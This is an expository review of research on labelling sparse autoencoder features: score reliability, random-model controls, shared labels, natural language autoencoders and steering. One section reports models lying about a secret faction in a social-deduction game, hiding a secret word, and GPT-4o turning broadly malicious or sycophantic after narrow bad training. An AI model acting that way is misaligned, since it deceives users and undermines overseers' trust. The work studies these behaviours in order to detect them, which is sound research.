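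Output evidence can also help find inputs that activate features no recorded text activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled these "dead" features in Gemma-2-2B and wrote prompts from their output labels and token lists. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. For about three-quarters of the features that became active, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. Activations near the start of a text are often unusual, so many of these features may not have a role in ordinary text.

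### What a high score leaves open

A label's score depends partly on luck. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one choice at a time, such as the random draw of activating texts or the wording of the label. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and a share near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. Estimates of this share can fall slightly below 0.

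| What changed (Pythia-160M) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Some of the variation in scores between sources of text may reflect real differences in the features' behavior, because a feature can behave differently in code and in prose. That can't explain variation between random draws from the same source. With simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The average score over all features barely changed, so reporting only averages hides the problem. Fuzzing agreed well with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' tests, but its sensitivity to the wording of the label also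 counts against it.

Averages can hide another problem because they weight every feature equally. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to total activation were less interpretable than the rest. An analysis of the model's behaviour relies most on these features.

A high score also doesn't show that the model learned what the label describes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the randomized models and labelled 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. In small models the trained version scored higher, as Bricken and colleagues also found in a one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues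 gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and scores fell to near chance.

One possible explanation is that a network with random weights still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "river" and little else. "The word 'river'" is then a correct label with a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. The label scores did not reflect this difference because they measure whether a label is accurate, and accurate labels for simple features are easy to write.

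In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they initialised each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or above throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, labels for this SAE had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. They conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

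That conclusion seems right, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Training could still change the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is all a detection test depends on. The decoder also had more freedom than "near its random starting point" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. Another version of the SAE had fixed, random encoder directions, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is a lot for random directions, but far from a match. The test also used random negatives, which favour vague labels, as in the "stop" example.

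### Labels that many features share

Even an accurate label may not identify a single feature, because several features can share it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that people had labelled for an earlier project on feature circuits. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 features. Picking one of the 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

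McCann proves that detection scoring can't penalise this. The score depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature, so two features with the same label that are active on exactly the same test texts must get the same score, however different their decoder directions or effects. But features with the same label are often active on different texts. The annotators noted that some "plural nouns" features are active in algebra and others in scientific text. A detection test with plural nouns from many kinds of text would lower the short label's score for these features. The usual test doesn't compare a feature with its neighbours, though, so it doesn't reward the longer label.

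McCann proposes a score that measures whether a label distinguishes a feature from a similar one. The scoring model sees two texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only the similar feature, and picks the text that fits the label better. If the labeled feature is active on plural nouns in algebra and the similar one on plural nouns in recipes, the label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well and scores about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" scores close to 1. McCann hasn't yet tested this score on real features.

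The 82.1% figure may not hold for other collections. Many of the labels concern singular and plural nouns or verbs, so the features are probably more alike than a random sample. The labels are also very short, averaging three words. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much. Language models tend to write longer descriptions, so automatic labels would probably share exact wording less often, but two differently worded labels can still be equally true of both features.

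### Describing an activation directly

Natural language autoencoders describe activation vectors in prose, without using a fixed set of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reconstructs the vector from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close, while the second learns to make it closer. For three Claude models, the trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

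An SAE label describes one feature in every text where it is active, whereas these paragraphs describe everything in a single vector, at one position in one text, and can mention a combination of ideas that no feature represents. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as the rhyme in the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and had the reader turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time.

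The descriptions also include made-up details. In the rabbit example, they quoted earlier lines that weren't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and treating individual details with suspicion. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

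Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a single claim was true. The model that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE has much less capacity to do this because its encoder is little more than a matrix multiplication.

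The researchers could count these errors because they had the original text to compare with. When a description says that the model suspects a test or plans to deceive someone, there is no such text to check it against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check with other methods, including attribution graphs, steering and searches of the training data. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

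## When does a feature's label fail to describe it?

A label may score badly because someone could have written a better one, or because the feature responds to several unrelated things and no short label would fit. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to tell these cases apart by scoring the same label in several ways. For clarity, a language model writes texts from the label, and the score is high if they activate the feature more strongly than random texts do. For purity, a language model marks which real texts contain the labelled concept, and the score is high if those texts activate the feature most. Suppose four texts are ranked by activation, and the first and fourth contain the concept. Counting from the top, the share of texts that contain it is 1 at the first text and 1/2 at the fourth, so purity is the average of the two, 0.75.

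One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Its clarity is low because texts written about belts don't activate it, while its purity is high because the real texts that activate it contain the word. This label is wrong but easy to fix. Another feature's label correctly names its main concept, but purity is low because other concepts activate the feature too.

Low purity can mean that a feature has several meanings or that its label is too narrow. A feature that responds to all musical instruments but is labelled "violins" will activate on texts about violins, but most of its strongest texts will mention other instruments. A feature with several meanings would get the same scores. Only trying a wider label would tell the two apart.

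### Too broad

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a labelling model to avoid labels whose texts fail to activate the feature. The labelling model is a copy of the instruction-tuned version of the model under study, and it is not given any activating texts. Instead, the researchers scale the feature's decoder direction to the length of the residual stream vector at a placeholder token and add it to that vector. The labelling model then writes a label.

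The labeling model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Further training makes the labeling model more likely to produce the highest-scoring label and less likely to produce a lower-scoring one. A second round repeats the process with the improved model.

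Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943, in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, described coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A text about an HTML button, written to match that label, gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written to match it gave 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. For feature 31936 in Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5's label was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence full of such verbs also gave 0. SAEExplainer's label was about film titles that contain the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles of this kind gave 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

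The verb label is far too broad, but it does cover the trigger, since "Hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s". He and colleagues instead treat the label as a hallucination. Their replacement may be too narrow, because nobody reports testing "She hates Paris" outside a title. The Dart text contains nearly every term in its label, so it can't show which terms the feature needs.

The broader comparison used 300 unseen features from each of two layers in each of three models. A language model wrote ten sentences from each label, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum.

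| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default labels (GPT-4o-mini) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

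The test favours SAEExplainer because it resembles the one SAEExplainer trained on, although the two used different prompts. In the two smaller models, most of the improvement over the default labels comes from using a stronger labelling model, and feedback from activations adds another 3 to 6 points. Paulo and colleagues had found that a stronger labeller hardly raised detection and fuzzing scores. This test is harder to pass with a vague label, which gives the writer little help in finding the trigger. About half of the sentences written from even the best labels still fail.

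SAEExplainer is also less likely to give similar labels to features with dissimilar decoder directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues took the tenth of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them were also in the tenth with the most similar labels. If label similarity were unrelated to direction similarity, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

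When the researchers raised the number of candidate labels from two to six and then ten, more of the sentences activated the feature, but the labels became worse at identifying the text the model wrote when they amplified the feature. They suggest that choosing labels by peak activation makes them narrower. A label for whatever activates a feature most strongly can therefore miss much of what else the feature does.

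### Accurate in English, less so in Serbian

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels on text unlike the examples they were generated from. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne recorded which features of Gemma-3-27B were active at the last token of 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and of paraphrases that native speakers had checked.

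The features carry over fairly well between languages and alphabets. Karne measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.39 across layers for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which share only their meaning, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Changing only the alphabet of a Serbian sentence left an overlap of 0.73.

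To test individual labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content, such as "airport" or "diseases and conditions". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on every other version of the sentence, and the table shows how often it wasn't.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
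|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Karne chose features that had already responded to the English and Russian versions, which partly explains the gap between English and Serbian. It doesn't explain the gap between Serbian's two alphabets, which is absent at layer 16 and grows to a factor of 1.35 at layer 53. Karne notes that Serbian is rare on the web and that its Cyrillic form is probably rarer than its Latin one, so the features seem to be least reliable on the forms that appear least in the model's training data.

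This test uses the labels only to exclude features that don't describe content, and including those features hardly changed the result. Labels from Gemini gave almost the same ratio at layer 53, 1.36. So the misses mostly show a limit of the features that isn't stated in their labels. Some misses may also come from the method, since a feature that is inactive at the last token of the Serbian sentence may have been active earlier in it. Karne adds that a more general feature may activate in place of a specific one.

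In a hand check of 60 misses, 92% of the labels at least partly fitted the texts that activate the feature most strongly. But the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences that the feature missed. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about prisoners' unclear demands, but missed the Cyrillic one. In such cases the feature was responding to something that the label doesn't name. The study therefore found that some labels are too broad, because the feature doesn't detect the concept in every language, and others are too narrow, because the feature also responds to something else.

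Karne suggests writing labels from examples in several languages and flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences. Nobody has yet tested either remedy.

### Text about deception and acts of deception

A label can fit the texts that activate a feature and still mislead someone who wants to use the feature. For example, the label "deception" may mean that a text is about deception or that the model is deceiving someone.

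In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such features with a game. The model secretly leads one faction and wins if the other players elect it president. They ask it directly which faction it belongs to, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. They ran 2 to 30 trials on each of 38 models, and every model lied at least once.

In Gemma 2, the researchers checked features that they had found by searching labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of them were inactive during most of the lies:

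- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only feature 5665, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers raised and lowered more than 100 features with related labels. Lowering any one of them as far as possible didn't stop the model from lying. Lowering a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked for at least some topics.

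These results could mean that people are misreading accurate labels. The answer "I am a Liberal" is a lie in the game, but it isn't about deception, so a feature that detects the topic of deception need not activate on it. Such a feature should activate on the rules of the game, which do mention deception. Measuring activity separately on the rules and on the model's speech would show whether the labels are wrong about the topic as well.

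The problem may also be in the features themselves. The model may not have a single feature for lying, or it may have several that can replace one another. Lowering three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but it also made the text much less coherent. The search would also have missed a lying feature whose label used other words. One feature that produced confessions when raised was labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations".

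The test is limited because its prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, which makes lying a normal move in the game, and because most models had too few trials for statistical conclusions, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. In a second experiment, on insider trading, feature activations, used without their labels, did separate answers that made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", so the separation may only show that one group of answers contained trades.

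*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that deception-labelled features do affect honesty. It steered a group of deception and role-play features in the same Llama model, which scored 0.44 on a benchmark of truthful answers with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. One of the features was labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues had also tested a feature with this label, without stopping the model's lies. The two results are compatible, because a group of features may change how a model answers factual questions without controlling whether it reveals its role in a game.

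In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) found a much stronger effect in Qwen3-4B. Their prompts gave the model a secret word to keep hidden, then asked for it. They used attribution graphs to find transcoder features related to secrecy and concealment, and kept the 112 that changed the outcome when steered. Suppressing the ten most frequent of these made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have withheld it.

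The model was following an instruction to keep a secret, which is a narrower kind of deception and one that the label "secrets/confidentiality" describes accurately. The suppression was also extreme, since Lim and colleagues subtracted five times each feature's activation, which takes it far below zero. When they raised the same ten features instead, the model withheld the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but revealed the word in half of the cases where it had previously withheld it. The labels helped the researchers find candidate features but didn't reliably predict even the direction of their effect.

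### Features that another SAE doesn't have

Delisle and Tan found that even an accurate label may describe a feature that doesn't recur when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applied a stricter test to whole SAEs and also examined the labels.

Researchers trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42% of 32,768 features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of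 the features in each appeared in none of the others.

The overlap fell when the SAE had more features or more of them active at a time, and rose with longer training. An older design that penalises the size of activations gave more overlap than one that keeps only the k largest activations.

On average, features found in more SAEs had higher-scoring labels, but some unshared features had good labels too. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. By contrast, both SAEs had a feature for percent signs, with labels that scored 0.95 and 0.97.

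The citation label correctly describes one unit of one SAE, but that doesn't show the model treats such abbreviations as a separate category. The other SAE must also represent this activity, perhaps by spreading it over several features with different boundaries. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activity, not as a list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this view. Although individual features changed between seeds, groups of them often covered the same small set of dimensions. For example, one SAE could have four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, while another covers the same space with (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Each feature in one set has a cosine of ½ or −½ with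 each feature in the other, so none would count as shared. A description of the whole group might still apply to both SAEs, even though a label for any one feature describes an arbitrary choice of direction.

They also found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually. Delisle and Tan's apparently contrary finding, that the most important features recur least, was mainly an effect of the dominant direction in the models' activity. Training a second SAE is therefore a reasonable way to check an important label, though it at least doubles the training compute.

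### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often each is the cause. They studied all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models wrote a label for each feature, and each label received scores for detection, fuzzing, and similarity to the activating texts.

Their system, DECODE, also measures how closely the three models' labels agree. It splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A phrase counts fully if all three models produced a similar phrase, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. If two labels are about missing things and the third is about legal citations, the agreement is one-third.

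Disagreement between the scores can help locate a label's fault. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label describes the right kind of text but not which tokens activate the feature. Agreement can mislead, however. For feature 10361, the labels agreed on "missing", and the detection and fuzzing scores were both better than chance. An expert who read this before looking at the texts searched them for the word "missing", found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert then looked more closely, found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted", and accepted the labels.

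Three interpretability researchers each inspected features and pairs of features for about two hours. A classifier trained on each researcher's 138 to 168 judgments then sorted the remaining features and pairs.

| Expert | Labels fit | Labels miss a pattern | No coherent pattern | Arbitrary split between two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 51% | 5% | 43% | 0.3% |
| P2 | 46% | 9% | 45% | 0.1% |
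| P3 | 45% | 9% | 46% | 0.3% |

In one arbitrary split, a feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label was accurate on its own, and the expert saw the problem only by comparing the two.

If these shares are right, better labels could help with fewer than one feature in ten, and most of the remaining failures would require a better SAE. But the shares are uncertain, because almost all of the 16,384 verdicts came from the classifier, which was less reliable than the experts. Kim and colleagues compared both with judgments of 233 features that one of them had made more slowly with help from Claude. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier 0.23 to 0.29. "No coherent pattern" also means only that nobody saw one in a small sample of activating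 texts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the category may include features with several meanings, or features whose meaning is clear only from their effect on the output.

SAEExplainer's results suggest that poor labels are the cause more often than this. In what appears to be the same SAE that contains the Dart feature, replacing GPT-4o-mini's labels with Claude's raised the share of sentences that activated the labelled feature from 28% to 49%. DECODE used three labelling models, including GPT-4o-mini, but none as strong as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gain from Claude's labels may have come from making adequate labels more specific, but some features that seem incoherent when labelled by a weak model probably do have a describable trigger.

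Experts still found problems that the scores missed. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score alone, they classed 58% of the reference-set features that had no coherent pattern as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of these features. One expert wanted to type in a sentence and see whether the feature became active, which the fixed examples didn't allow. SAGE and SAEExplainer automate that check, which is probably the most useful one to add. It can expose a label that is too broad, and with sentences in several languages it could also find the gaps that Karne measured.

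## Which evidence predicts what happens when a feature is changed?

Running a sentence through the model shows whether a feature activates on it, but not what the model would do if someone increased the feature's activation or removed the feature. People often want a name for a feature to help them predict this.

An early comparison of methods suggested that a feature's label is a poor guide to what happens when the feature is changed. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, when answering open-ended prompts. For the logit lens, they converted the stream to token scores, raised the score of "coffee" above all the others, and converted the scores back with an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix. For SAEs, they searched Neuronpedia's labels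 for a feature about the topic and raised its activation. They also tested tuned lenses, linear probes, steering vectors (directions computed from contrasting sentences), and asking for the topic in the prompt.

For edits of the same size, the two lenses generally made the models mention the topic more often than the SAE features did. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels. A feature labelled as references to coffee, for example, sometimes represented "beans" and "coffee beans", so raising it only sometimes led to mentions of coffee. But the test also favoured the lenses, because a reply counted as a success if it contained the topic word, and a lens lets the researcher pick that exact word. The logit lens couldn't be used for one of the harder tasks, answering in French, because no small set of tokens stands for a language. Prompting gave more coherent replies than any of the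 interventions.

The SAE edits were also almost perpendicular to the lens edits, even when both worked. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that SAE features tend to concern tokens the model has already read, while the lenses concern the next token.

### Reading a token and writing one

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines two scores based on that idea. Both start from the 20 tokens the logit lens ranks highest for a feature.

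The input score measures whether the 20 listed tokens activate the feature. Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these highest-activation tokens that are on the list.

The output score measures whether raising the feature makes the model more likely to write a token from the list. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. Then they computed

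P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

output score = P with the feature raised − P without it

where p is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest, r is its rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, the first factor is almost 1. So if steering lifts one of the listed tokens from almost nothing to a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

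Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and features in the layers between had low scores on both. Very few features scored high on both.

One of their examples shows why. A feature in layer 8 activates on "primary", and its promoted tokens are forms of the same word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Raising a feature that represents the word just read will usually promote other words. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its promoted tokens include forms of "hair". Raising it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's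 hair.

Even the exceptions mostly follow this pattern. A feature in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Raising the feature made the model write about "lenses", a word further down the same list. That counts as a success under the output score, although the text isn't about contact in general.

The scores are less informative about features whose trigger and effect are both clear but different. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a feature that is active in sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. It would probably have a low input score because "competition" isn't on the list of words it promotes. A feature with a low input score can therefore still have a clear trigger.

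### How much does the output score help?

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in the replies. Replies contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random didn't help. Depth explains only part of the gain, since later-layer features averaged about 0.8 without a filter. But this test is close to circular, because the output score already measures whether steering makes tokens from the list more likely.

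Their second test is more independent and uses AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that pairs SAE features with described concepts. A language model rates whether the steered reply includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings.

| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
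| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns directions from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, comparing their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' published scores. Relative to their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages presumably also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include them all, so the higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards an omitted concept.

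The output score seems to be a good way to reject features. It takes one run of the model per feature, and a feature that fails it is unlikely to put the tokens it promotes into the text. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma Scope, so it is unclear whether the same cut-offs suit other SAEs. Cho and colleagues found that single-token features from Llama Scope, another SAE collection, were largely redundant. After they removed one, its token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time.

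### Choosing features by how much their activation changed

The output score requires a list of tokens that represent the behaviour being studied. No such list exists for a behaviour like giving malicious advice, so researchers at OpenAI started from the behaviour instead.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then becomes malicious in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

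"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. It kept the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test prompts rose most after harmful training. It then steered with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

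The strongest of the "misaligned persona" features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other features had labels about sarcasm. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. The name "misaligned persona" is therefore too coarse to predict what any one of these features will do.

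Wang and colleagues ranked the features by how much their activation had risen. Only four of the ten features with the strongest steering effects were in the top 100, and the lowest was 573rd. Activation change worked as a first filter but was a poor guide to which features had the largest effects. The team did not test steering on features ranked below 1,000th.

A feature's activation can also change without any visible effect. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the model's misalignment score was zero. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, which seems reasonable, but inferring this model's behaviour from the activation would have given the wrong answer.

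### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced the first filter with gradient attribution. Their method needs only one model, as long as it sometimes gives good answers and sometimes bad ones to the same prompt. They sample one answer of each kind and estimate which features made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

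Let x_t be the stream at token t of the prompt, x̄ its average over many texts, and g_t the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to x_t. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. For each answer, the attribution of feature i at token t is

attribution = −(g_t · dᵢ) × ((x_t − x̄) · dᵢ)

The attribution estimates how much the loss would rise if the residual stream's component along dᵢ were reset to its average value. The researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens, subtract the result for the good answer from the result for the bad one, and average the differences over many pairs.

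For example, suppose the stream is 5 above average along direction dᵢ. If g_t · dᵢ is −0.02 for the bad answer and 0.01 for the good one, the attributions are 0.10 and −0.05. The direction therefore raised the log-probability of the bad answer by an estimated 0.15 relative to the good one. Comparing activations on the prompt could not have distinguished the two answers, because the prompt comes before either answer and its activations are the same for both, while the gradients differ.

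Dupre la Tour and Mossing's setup adds two limits to the errors common to all gradient attribution. The method covers only prompt tokens, so a feature that becomes active while the model is writing gets no credit. It also uses the stream's component along the decoder direction, not the feature's activation. If x_t − x̄ is 5 times the direction (1, 0), then a second feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6) has a component of 4, even if the SAE's encoder leaves it inactive. The method therefore ranks directions, and features with similar directions can share the credit for one feature's effect.

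They tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they used 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. For each model, they steered with the 100 features that had the largest difference in attribution, and with the 100 that had the largest difference in activation between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the new answers for the first model.

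In both models, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. These results don't quite confirm what an attribution estimates. Raising a feature in a well-behaved model shows that the feature can produce the behaviour. Showing that it caused those 35 bad answers would require ablating it on the same 35 prompts. Lowering the feature in the misbehaving model comes closer because it shows that the behaviour becomes rarer without the feature, but steering can push a feature far below its usual range.

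Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish the gradient alone, which identifies features that could cause an answer if their activations were increased, from attribution, which also requires the features to be active on the prompt. In a vision model, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) found that steering with the features that had the largest gradients produced a somewhat larger response at low strength, but the response levelled off sooner. It also found that weighting features by activation disturbed other features less when steering with many features at once.

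### How the features got their names

The same feature came first in both of OpenAI's case studies, and it was also the strongest one for steering. Raising it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40% (presumably percentage points). The researchers had three kinds of evidence about what to call it:

- The promoted tokens included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil".
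- GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments about policy, government and ideology.
- GPT-5 described the text that the model wrote under steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary.

They named it the "provocative" feature, based on the tokens and the steered text. A label written from the activating texts alone would have been something like "political commentary". A search of such labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would have missed the feature.

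Token lists are not always this helpful. Wang and colleagues' "sarcastic advice" feature promotes "align", "preferably" and "mission". A feature in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) is active at the start of answers in question-and-answer text but promotes "Member", "Brad" and "Nobody". These features are in the middle of the model, so they may act mostly through later layers.

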